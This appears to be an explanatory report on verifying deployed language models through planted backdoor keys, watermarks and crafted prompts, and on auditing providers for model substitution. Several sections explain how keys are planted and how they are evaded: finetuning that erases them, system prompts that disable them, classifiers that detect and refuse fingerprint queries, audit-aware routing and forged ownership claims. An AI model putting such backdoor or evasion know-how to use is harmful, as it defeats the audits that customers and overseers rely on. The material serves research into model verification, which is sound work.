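# Active fingerprinting of large language models: planted backdoors, watermarks and crafted prompts, and what they can verify about a deployed model

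## What is being verified, and who controls the model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Most people use these models over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user or program names a model in the request, and a company's computers return text, but nothing in that text proves which model wrote it. Fingerprinting means recognising a model by an identifying pattern in its behaviour. In active fingerprinting, someone makes the pattern appear by training a secret response into the model, marking the text while the model generates it, or asking questions that different models answer differently.

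Paying customers have an interest in verifying which model answers them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a provider who advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but answers with the 70-billion-parameter version because it costs less to run. They also allow for more innocent motives, since a provider may send requests to another model when the machines for the advertised one are overloaded. In either case, a researcher who publishes results for the larger model would be reporting output that came at least partly from a different model.

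Safety evaluations have the same problem. If an evaluator finds before release that a model refuses a certain class of dangerous requests, later users can rely on that finding only if the service offered under the model's name behaves like the model the evaluator tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives a case where this condition failed without any deceit. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model became unusually agreeable, and the company rolled the change back within four days. The name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

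### From weights to text

A model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Given the text so far, the weights determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a language model this way.

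Choosing each token is called decoding. Most services sample, meaning they draw each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is near zero, the most likely token is almost always chosen.

Several things can change a model's replies while its name stays the same. Finetuning changes the model's weights by training it further. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 bits per number instead of 16, which saves memory and shifts the model's output probabilities slightly. A system prompt adds the provider's instructions before the user's message, often without showing them to the user.

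Some services return token log probabilities with the text, meaning the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. These are much richer evidence than the words alone, but not every provider returns them. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. OpenAI has since withheld them for many newer models. Reasoning models do not support them, according to an error message a user posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Users also have less control over decoding than before. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.8 that sets the temperature to a non-default value. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, warns that for Claude Sonnet 5 such settings have no effect,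 although the request still succeeds. An outsider therefore often has only text, produced under settings they did not choose.

### Owner, provider and auditor

The owner trained the model and holds its original weights. The provider runs the service that people query. The auditor is an outside party, perhaps a customer or a research group, who wants to know whether the provider is running the model it claims to. An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read replies, but cannot see the weights or the serving software. To reach a verdict, the auditor also needs a reference model, which is a copy or an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) that the auditor trusts to be the claimed model.

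A model's owner and its provider are often the same company. Anthropic serves Claude and OpenAI serves GPT models, and each controls the weights, the serving software and the model's name. An outsider who doubts such a service has no independent copy of the model to compare it with, and can at best compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones.

Verification is easier when the owner has published the weights and a hosting company serves the model, because anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and run a reference model privately. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers only this case, and assumes the auditor can draw as many replies as needed from the reference model and read its probabilities.

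A reseller, or relay, offers one API for many models and passes each request on to somebody else's servers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relay may rewrite the prompt, override the settings, and send the request either to the advertised model or to a cheaper one, without the customer seeing any of this. If the advertised model has closed weights, the natural reference is the owner's official endpoint, which gives the auditor text but no probabilities. Miao and colleagues used official endpoints for most of their references and hosted their own copies only for two open-weight models. Some services, such as Microsoft's Azure, fall between hosting and reselling. Azure serves OpenAI's closed models under an agreement with OpenAI.

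### A test of equality

What the auditor compares is a pair of probability distributions. Write $P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the service returns reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model with the same decoding settings. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x) \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and reply } y$$

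$$H_1:\; P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x) \text{ for at least one prompt } x \text{ and reply } y$$

The auditor collects replies from both sides, calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if $H_0$ were true, and rejects $H_0$ when that probability falls below a threshold, commonly 5%. The threshold is the false alarm rate the auditor accepts, which is the share of honest services the test will wrongly flag. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real substitution.

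A single prompt on which the replies reliably differ is enough to refute $H_0$, but agreement on a thousand prompts doesn't confirm it, because the replies could still differ on others. Published versions of the test state the hypothesis over different sets of prompts. Zhu and colleagues use all prompts, Cai and colleagues use the prompts a user would typically send, and Miao and colleagues use a list of test requests fixed in advance. The version with a short list is the only one that anyone can check directly, but it also gives the customer the weakest guarantee.

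Equality in this sense concerns behaviour. A host that runs the right weights behind a hidden system prompt should fail, while a host that runs different weights would pass if its replies were identical. Miao and colleagues state that their audit cannot distinguish a different model from some other change in the serving software.

The claimed model is also hard to define when its owner keeps adjusting it. OpenAI used to return a label called `system_fingerprint` with its replies, meant to identify the configuration that had served the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these labels. The name gpt-4.1 produced 223 distinct labels. Even the name with the fewest, a dated snapshot from May 2024 that customers treat as frozen, produced 37. OpenAI does not document precisely what changes the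 label, so these counts are not evidence that the weights changed. But they suggest that the configuration around the weights changes constantly, and that an outside test has to tolerate such changes to avoid flagging honest services.

A dishonest provider need not substitute on every request. Under mixed routing it sends a fraction $q$ of requests to another model and the rest to the claimed one, so that the service's replies follow

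$$P_{\text{mixed}} = (1 - q)\,P_{\text{claimed}} + q\,P_{\text{other}}$$

Cai and colleagues write $p$ for the share that goes to the claimed model, so their $p$ is $1 - q$. Suppose that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, the claimed model answers "7" in 80% of its replies and the substitute does so in 30%. With $q = 0.2$, the service answers "7" in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of replies. This shrinks the gap the auditor has to detect from 50 percentage points to 10. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the audit needs about twenty-five times as many queries.

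That calculation assumes a constant $q$, but a provider can vary it. Zhu and colleagues let $q$ depend on the prompt and on the history of past requests. Miao and colleagues add the customer's service tier, system load, and the provider's suspicion that a request is part of an audit. If $q$ is zero for every prompt the auditor sends, the service matches the reference on all of them, however often the auditor repeats them, even if ordinary customers always get the substitute.

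### Ownership and audit

Much of the fingerprinting literature deals with a different test, in which an owner who suspects theft or a breach of licence checks whether a model is derived from their own. Xu and colleagues cite an example from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. An owner in that position expects whoever has the model to alter it, by finetuning it or merging it with others, and wants a fingerprint that survives those changes.

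An auditor wants to know whether a service is running exactly the claimed model, and for this purpose a fingerprint's ability to survive changes to the model is a defect. Suppose a host finetunes an open-weight model in a way that weakens its safety training, and the model still gives the owner's planted fingerprint response. The owner can correctly conclude from this response that the model descends from the original, but an auditor who treats it as a pass would approve a model that should have failed.

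For this reason, Zhu and colleagues describe the aim of fingerprinting as opposite to that of auditing. They add that earlier work found fingerprinting methods unable to detect quantized substitutes. That work, by Cai and colleagues, is narrower than the remark implies. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance, and they asked models to identify themselves. Neither experiment involved a planted fingerprint. The claim that planted fingerprints also miss quantized substitutes is a reasonable inference from what their designers set out to achieve, but it is not based on measurement.

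The two questions overlap when the service runs an entirely unrelated model. The answer to both is then no, and a fingerprint built to prove ownership can in principle reveal that.

### Active and passive

Zhu and colleagues list three active methods. An owner can finetune a model so that a secret prompt, the planted key, triggers a fixed, unusual reply. Whoever generates the text can embed a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the choice of words that the holder of a secret key can detect. Or someone can send crafted prompts, written or optimised so that different models answer them differently; their example is LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight such prompts. Passive fingerprinting, in their usage, looks for patterns in a model's ordinary output.

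Miao and colleagues instead call a method active only if it implants a mark in the model or its decoding beforehand. They class LLMmap as passive because it does not change the served model. Xu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but call methods that modify the model "invasive" and those that do not "intrinsic". They also note that "model fingerprinting" once referred only to methods that modify nothing, while planted keys were called watermarks.

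Miao and colleagues write that active methods depend on the model owner's cooperation, so a third-party auditor cannot apply them after the fact. Their definition of "active" makes this nearly true by construction. Under Zhu and colleagues' wider definition, the claim has to be checked for each method, since anyone with an account can send a crafted prompt. From here on, this report uses "active" in the wider sense, which covers all three methods.

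### Names that openly cover several models

A service can answer from a second model without cheating. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that the classifiers link to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In the formula, $q$ is then zero for most prompts and close to one for a few subjects, and the provider has disclosed the substitution. Anthropic also launched the same underlying model under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

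The system card (Anthropic's technical documentation for the model), as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, said that one safeguard would "limit effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) described the effect as a default to a less capable model. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic promised that these requests too would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. For a short time, customers of the owner's own service faced undisclosed routing that depended on what they asked.

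Even when a provider discloses which model answered, a product built on its API may not pass that information on to users. Each response from Anthropic's API names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. But a customer of the code editor Cursor who asked how to recognise a fallback was told, in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, that the editor had no indicator for it and kept showing the request as Fable 5. The customer would have to check the usage records.

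An auditor has to test such a service against the routing its owner has declared. Comparing every reply with Fable 5 alone would flag an honest provider whenever a test prompt triggered a classifier. According to the developer guide, once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later requests in it can go straight to that model for about an hour, so the right model to compare against for a harmless prompt may depend on the auditor's earlier prompts in the conversation.

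## Finetuning a secret prompt and reply into the model

A planted key is a backdoor, a hidden response that only someone who knows the trigger can set off. Researchers mostly study backdoors as attacks, but here the owner installs one to recognise the model later. Planting the key requires changing the weights before release, so an outside auditor cannot do it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, were the first to finetune a secret prompt and reply into large models that generate text. Earlier work had covered smaller models that classify text. They planted a key because comparing weights does not settle where a model came from, even when the weights are public. In their measurements, the weights of Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, were further from those of Llama 2 7B than were the weights of Amber, an unrelated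 model with the same architecture.

### From secret prompt to query

The owner begins by choosing the prompts and replies. Xu, Wang and colleagues used ten prompts, each a scrambled string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random entries from the model's vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten shared one reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Such strings rarely occur in normal use, so customers are unlikely to trigger the reply by accident, and a thief would struggle to guess them.

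Next the owner mixes the secret pairs with ordinary training examples, because a model trained only on nonsense strings may start to produce nonsense elsewhere. Xu, Wang and colleagues added five ordinary instructions with normal answers for each of their ten secret pairs, which made 60 training examples in total.

Finetuning then raises the probability of the secret reply. In the version that worked best through an API, training minimises

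$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$$

over the secret pairs, with the same loss on the ordinary examples. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th secret prompt and $y$ for the shared reply. A term is large when the model finds the reply improbable and falls to zero when the model is certain of it. Planting the keys in a 13-billion-parameter model took under a minute on one GPU.

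Before release the owner checks that the model recalls the keys and still scores as well as before on standard benchmarks. The measure of recall is the fingerprint success rate, the share of secret prompts that draw the right reply:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{model's reply to } x_i = y\right]$$

The owner then publishes the weights and keeps the prompts private. To test a suspicious service later, the owner sends it the secret prompts through its API like any other customer and computes the same rate from its replies. While later methods accept far fewer matches, Xu, Wang and colleagues normally required all ten replies to match. They also repeated some tests ten times at a temperature of 0.7, since an outsider often cannot control that setting.

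They tried the method on 11 models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. To imitate users who adapt a model for their own purposes, they finetuned the fingerprinted models on public instruction and conversation datasets. This produced 51 descendants, each trained on roughly 45,000 to 219,000 further examples.

### Full finetuning and the adapter

The simplest variant, full finetuning, lets training change every weight. With the bare prompts described above, the models learned the keys, but their scores on a set of language-understanding tests fell sharply. After the later finetuning, ten of the eleven models recalled only 32% to 44% of the keys.

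Two changes repaired most of the damage. The first was to wrap the secret string in an ordinary-looking chat in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message. The second was to train on the reply alone, as in the formula for $L$. Training had previously covered the whole example, so the model was also learning to predict the random string. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested the improved version on four models and three finetuning datasets. Eleven of the twelve resulting descendants recalled every key, and the twelfth recalled 75%. At a temperature of 0.7, average recall was between 87.5% and 100%.

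The improved version didn't lower average benchmark scores. Over 24 tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B's average rose from 52.7 to 53.4 and Mistral 7B's from 56.6 to 57.2. The researchers suggest that the ordinary training examples made the models slightly better at following instructions. But the key became less exact. After one of the finetuning runs, 36% of similar-looking strings also triggered the reply in Llama 2 13B, although ordinary prompts never did.

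The second variant, which uses an adapter, changes much less of the model. A language model first uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes the embeddings through many further layers. The owner freezes those layers and trains only the table and a small extra module, the adapter. The adapter replaces the prompt's embeddings $E$ with $E + EAB$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. The owner publishes the model but keeps the adapter private.

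To check a suspect model, the owner takes its embedding table, attaches the private adapter, and puts both in front of the remaining layers of the original model. In this test, all 51 descendants recalled every key. Most of the suspect's weights play no part in the test, and many popular finetuning methods leave the embedding table unchanged, which makes the result less surprising. The fingerprint also had very little effect on benchmark scores, and the averages for the Llama 2 models did not change.

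But no API returns the embedding table, and without the adapter the published model does not respond to the secret prompts. The adapter variant therefore works only on a suspect model whose weights the owner can read. To check a model through an API, the owner must have planted the fingerprint with full finetuning or with a weaker variant that trains only the embedding table. The paper's central finding, that later finetuning does not erase the fingerprint, comes mainly from the adapter variant, so it provides little evidence about hosted services.

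### Tying the reply to the question

The owner also has to convince other people that a key was planted. Every model gives odd replies to some prompts, and a dishonest claimant could collect a few from another owner's model, then present them as planted. Xu, Wang and colleagues concede that full finetuning itself offers no defence against this. An owner could pick a prompt so generic that many models would answer it the same way, and the researchers would rely on a third party to reject such keys.

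Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a cryptographic hash function to choose the reply instead of leaving the choice to the owner. A hash function turns any text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but the slightest change gives an unrelated one. The only known practical way to find a text that gives a chosen number is to try many texts.

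The owner writes a set $Q$ of, say, ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question $q_i$ the owner joins the question, the whole question set and the whole reply list into one text and hashes it:

$$H_i = \text{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R), \qquad j = H_i \bmod 256$$

The remainder $j$, a number from 0 to 255, determines which reply the model must learn for that question. Finetuning then plants the ten pairs much as before. In a dispute, the owner reveals the questions, the reply list and the hash function, and anyone can recompute which replies the model should give. Each hash covers the full set, so changing one question reassigns all ten replies. A claimant who notices an odd reply in another company's model therefore can't simply write it down as a key, because the hash will almost certainly assign a different reply.

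To prepare their keys for services that add a system prompt, Russinovich and colleagues also trained each question with many different system prompts and with a few random tokens before and after it. They tested the keys under seven system prompts, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate. Without this extra training, some keys failed completely. With it, questions made of random tokens kept over 99% of their strength (the probability that the model gives the expected reply), and questions in natural English kept 83% on average. The extra training adds time to planting, which took from 8 minutes to about 10 hours, depending on the model, on a machine with eight GPUs.

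### The chance of a false match

An unrelated model may give some of the expected replies by luck. Suppose that it picks each reply at random from the 256 candidates, that the owner asks ten questions, and that the owner claims the model if at least three replies match. Each question then matches with probability 1/256, and the chance of a false claim is

$$P(\text{at least 3 matches}) = \sum_{m=3}^{10} \binom{10}{m} \left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{m} \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{10-m} \approx 7 \times 10^{-6}$$

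or about 7 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the case of exactly three matches: there are 120 ways to choose three questions out of ten, and each has a probability of about 1 in 17 million. If two matches were enough, the chance would rise almost a hundredfold, to about 7 in 10,000. If the owner insisted on all ten, luck would be out of the question, but a model that had forgotten a single key would escape.

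Russinovich and colleagues accept two matches out of ten, but they use a probability lower than 1/256 for each match. A model can reply with something outside the 256 listed phrases, so its chance of giving the right one may be far below 1/256. In the four models they measured before planting the fingerprint, the average was below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more matches in ten is about 4.5 in 100,000.

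Both calculations treat the ten matches as independent, but real models have habits that make some matches likely to occur together. Chat models begin many answers with the same few phrases, such as "Sure". If the hash assigns "Sure" to three of the ten questions, a model that opens every answer that way will match all three. A system prompt that asks for cheerful agreement can have the same effect on a model without the habit. Related models also tend to share habits, so a set of questions and replies that wrongly matches one of them may wrongly match the whole family.

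The hash partly solves the problem by spreading the expected replies evenly over the candidates. Averaged over all the lists an owner might have drawn, a single habit matches only about one question in 256. But the owner uses just one of those lists, and the average doesn't protect a service whose habits happen to match it. The owner can at least test for this by putting the questions to many models that never received the keys and counting the matches.

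The calculation also assumes that the claimant fixed the questions before seeing the model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues argue that forgery without finetuning is infeasible because the chance of guessing all $k$ replies is at most $(1/256)^k$, but their rule requires only two matches. Under the simple model above, a dishonest claimant who could keep changing the question set would need about 1,500 attempts on average to get two matches and about 140,000 to get three. A computer can calculate that many hashes in seconds. The hash is therefore convincing only if the claimant can also prove that the list existed before the disputed model did.

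### Competing claims

Even a genuine hash does not show who made the model, because anyone who downloads a model can finetune their own key into it and then point to a real planted key. Xu, Wang and colleagues planted three sets of keys in Llama 2 7B, one after another. With the adapter variant, all three sets remained readable after further finetuning. Several parties can therefore hold valid keys to the same model. The researchers compare successive planting with an open-source licence that requires each new developer to keep the earlier notices.

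Russinovich and colleagues settle such cases by date. Suppose company P publishes a model containing its key, company Q finetunes it and adds another key, and company R finetunes the result. Both P and Q can find their keys in R's model. P wins by showing that its key was already in Q's version. This works when the earlier versions are still available and their dates are not in dispute.

Several papers propose using a trusted third party. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest that owners deposit their keys and adapters with one, and that users disregard claims from anyone who has not registered. They admit that setting up a fair registry may be harder than the verification itself. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the third party a larger role. A registration authority draws a random secret for each owner and chooses the test texts, so that the owner cannot pick ones that suit the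 claim. A judge, not the owner, queries the suspect service.

Xiong and colleagues were also concerned that, to convince a court, an owner normally has to show at least one secret prompt and its reply, which reveals to the accused company what to look for. In their scheme, the judge uses a new text each time, and a secret encoder, kept outside the model, scrambles the text before it goes to the service.

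It is unclear how much weight a court would give any of this. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, expect that an owner would need evidence beyond a planted signal, such as records of training data, logs of computer use or electricity bills.

### Making room for thousands of keys

An owner needs many keys if testing a key may expose it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, assume the worst case, in which every key becomes useless after one test. They also want the owner to be able to give each business partner a copy of the model with different keys, so that the owner can tell who leaked a copy.

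Each key distorts the model a little. Random strings as prompts do the least harm, but a provider can easily spot them. Prompts in plain English are hard to spot, but earlier methods paired them with random replies, so training has to push each reply from almost zero probability to near certainty. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to follow a sentence about proteins with a remark on Le Corbusier's architecture. The performance of Llama 3.1 8B dropped significantly with more than 256 such keys.

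Nasery and colleagues instead choose replies that are plausible but unlikely. Their procedure, Perinucleus sampling, uses the model's own probabilities for the next token after the secret prompt. It sorts the tokens from most to least likely, sets aside the top ones until they add up to at least 80%, and picks one of the next three at random. If the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 2% and so on, the first three tokens add up to 85%, so the reply is one of the tokens with 5%, 3% or 2%. The chosen replies had an average probability of 1.4% before planting. For the sentence about proteins, which breaks off after "they play a vital role", the reply begins "as enzymes in the body". Training has to make such a reply dominant without having to teach the model something absurd.

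Two further measures limit the damage. After each training step, the software averages the model's new and original weights, with the original weights counting for 75% of the average. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text generated by the original model. With all these measures, the researchers planted 24,576 keys in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in performance on six standard benchmarks. On Gemma, Mistral and the chat version of Llama 3.1, the loss was about 5% of the original score.

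The two measures reduce the damage to the model's performance, but fewer keys survive later finetuning. With 1,024 keys planted, the benchmark average was 61.1 with the measures and 58.0 without them. After the researchers finetuned both models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, 77% of the keys still worked in the protected model, compared with 97% in the unprotected one. The share that survives is smaller when more keys are planted. Of 8,192 keys, just over 60% survived, which still leaves nearly 5,000.

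A plausible reply is weaker evidence than an absurd one, because an unrelated model might produce it too. Nasery and colleagues limit this risk through the random choice among $k$ candidate tokens. As long as that choice stays secret, no unrelated model can match a key with an average probability above $1/k$. If the owner tests $M$ keys and requires $m$ matches, the chance of a false claim is at most

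$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With $k = 3$, as in the main experiments, ten matches out of ten guarantee only that the chance of a false positive is below about 1.4 in 10,000. Sixty matches out of a hundred bring the bound below one in a million, so an owner can make up for weak keys by testing more of them. The bound is conservative. When the researchers tried 1,024 keys on public models without the fingerprint, most gave the expected reply a probability well below 10%.

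A large supply of keys also helps trace leaks. Companies that each hold a copy of the model could compare their copies and spot any key that appears in only one. Nasery and colleagues therefore place each key in a random selection of the copies, so that any small group shares some keys without knowing which. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three companies working together, this method nearly always identified at least one of the three once each copy carried about 500 keys.

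### How long planted keys last

Most of the evidence on durability comes from researchers proposing their own fingerprint, who tend to find their method sturdy and older ones fragile. Two of these comparisons, by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *CTCC*, are particularly useful because they test the methods described above under many conditions. Both groups finetuned fingerprinted models on public instruction data, and their results were very different from the original ones.

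| Test | Keys | Result after further finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Wang and colleagues | Instructional Fingerprinting, improved full finetuning | 75% to 100% of keys recalled |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% recalled on Llama 2 and Llama 3, 75% to 100% on Mistral |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Instructional Fingerprinting, 8 keys | reliably detected in 1 of 18 cases |
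| Russinovich and colleagues | Chain & Hash | still detectable in all cases, though one needed 270 trials |
| Xu, Zhao and colleagues | Chain & Hash | 0% recalled on all three models |
| Nasery and colleagues | Scalable fingerprinting, 8,192 keys | over 60% recalled |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Scalable fingerprinting, up to 1,024 keys | reliably detected in 1 of 18 cases |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers planted the keys. Xu, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs less compute because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xu, Wang and colleagues had already found that keys planted this way are easier to erase, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may explain some of their zeros. They used the chat-style prompts, for which the original paper reported 75% to 100% recall. The figure of about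 40% that they cite from that paper as comparable is for the bare prompts. Their version of Chain & Hash contained only the ten question-and-reply pairs, apparently without the varied system prompts and padding that its inventors added to make the keys last.

The two studies also measure survival differently. Nasery and colleagues count the keys that survive, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues test whether enough survive to pass a threshold, so a model that kept many keys could still count as a failure. A strict threshold does not explain the failure of Instructional Fingerprinting, for which Gloaguen and colleagues required only one correct reply out of eight. Finetuning often destroys planted keys, so an owner who finds none cannot conclude that a model is unrelated.

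Quantization harms planted keys much less. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, both older methods passed every test at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Instructional Fingerprinting still passed every test, but scalable fingerprinting failed on two of three models. These results are milder than the same paper's statement that memorised keys often fail to survive quantization. Russinovich and colleagues found that their keys lost at most 2.5% of their strength at 8 bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found Instructional Fingerprinting intact at 4 bits and Chain & Hash nearly intact, except on Llama 3, where recall fell to 70%. These measurements support the earlier inference that a planted key can seldom be used to tell whether a copy has been quantized.

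A provider can also make the keys fail without changing the weights. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues on three models, a short system prompt naming the company that runs the service stopped Instructional Fingerprinting from working on the smallest model and scalable fingerprinting from working on the two larger ones. In a test by Russinovich and colleagues, a request to answer courteously cut the probability of the expected Instructional Fingerprinting reply to below 4%. Nasery and colleagues raised detection under a system prompt from 55% to over 98% by training the keys together with varied system prompts.

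Some keys are also easy to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify whether prompts and replies looked like part of a fingerprint test. It flagged those from Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the plain-English prompts from scalable fingerprinting. It also flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary prompts and replies, so a provider could refuse to answer the prompts it detects. Owners therefore face a trade-off, because the random strings that are easiest to filter also held up best under system prompts in Russinovich and colleagues' tests.

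Newer designs try to avoid the choice by dropping the fixed prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues train the model to add a statistical mark to its text whenever it answers in one domain, such as French. Using 1,000 queries, they detected the mark in every setting they tried. According to *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), most fingerprints that work through an API still rely on private prompts and replies. Its method is to train a model to arrange its conclusions in certain patterns within one subject area, then look for those patterns across many ordinary questions.

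Xu, Zhao and colleagues keep the fixed reply but train the model to give it when a user contradicts an earlier message, for instance by saying they dislike water and later that they drank three bottles that day. After finetuning, recall ranged from 41% to 100%. Because the model learns this rule rather than a list of sentences, the owner can write new contradictions when old ones become known.

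## Watermarking the generated text and testing for the mark

A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that runs through a model's ordinary text, whereas a planted key shows only when someone sends the secret prompt. Watermarks are mostly designed to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, and ordinary ones are poorly suited to telling one model from another.

### The green-list watermark

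The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It leaves the model unchanged and alters only how the software picks each token:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 tokens or more.
2. The software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens of the text into a pseudorandom function. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
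3. That output decides which tokens go on a "green" list, which covers a fixed share $g$ of the vocabulary. The remaining tokens are "red".
4. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

If $p_k$ is the model's original probability for token $k$ and $P_G$ is the total probability of all green tokens, the new probability is

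$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{\delta}}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)P_G} \;\text{ for green tokens}, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)P_G} \;\text{ for red ones}$$

Suppose two words are equally likely, one green and one red. With $\delta = 2$, the probability of the green word rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change at every step because the preceding tokens change, so the text doesn't show an obvious preference for particular words.

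To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. This requires the key and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but not the model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a public version without a secret key, so anyone can test for the mark.

If the writer knew nothing about the lists, each token had a probability $g$ of being green. A text of $T$ tokens should then contain about $gT$ green ones. The z-score measures how far the actual count $G$ lies above that number, in standard deviations:

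$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1 - g)}}$$

With a green share of 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 6.1$. If it contains 80, $z$ is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when $z$ is above 4, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000 and, in this example, requires at least 75 green tokens.

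These rates come from the normal distribution, which only approximates the real one. For 80 green tokens out of 200, the approximation gives a rate of about 1 in 2 million, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 450,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that the z-test's measured false alarm rate was higher than the theoretical one. An auditor who needs a very low rate should use the exact calculation.

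Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, generating about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens for each setting. With $g = 0.25$, the detector identified 73% of the watermarked texts at $\delta = 1$ and 99% at $\delta = 2$, and it flagged none of the human-written texts at either setting. A larger $\delta$ makes the watermark easier to detect but leads the model to choose more words it would not otherwise have chosen.

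### Short, predictable and repetitive text

For a given share of green tokens, $z$ grows with the square root of the text's length. The 40% share in the example above would give a $z$ of only 2.4 in a text of 50 tokens, well below the threshold.

Predictable text is hard to watermark because the model has few plausible tokens to choose from. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red and every other token is green, a $\delta$ of 2 lowers that only to about 99.3%, so the model will almost certainly write "Obama" and the detector will count a red token.

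The failures Kirchenbauer and colleagues show are of this kind. A sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format scored 2.4. A passage the model had memorised almost word for word scored −1.1, slightly below chance. When the researchers set aside the quarter of texts with the least varied word choices, the detector caught all the rest. Someone testing a service for a watermark should therefore ask for long, open-ended answers and avoid code or short facts.

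Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. This matters particularly in an audit, because a service that receives many similar prompts will repeat phrases in its answers.

### SynthID-Text

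Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, for Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Like the green list, it changes only how the software picks tokens, and its detector works without the model.

The software picks each token by a knockout tournament, described in *MirrorMark* (2026). For a tournament with $L$ rounds, the software draws $2^L$ candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. It then pairs them at random. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine each token's value for each round, and the candidate with the higher value wins its pair. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

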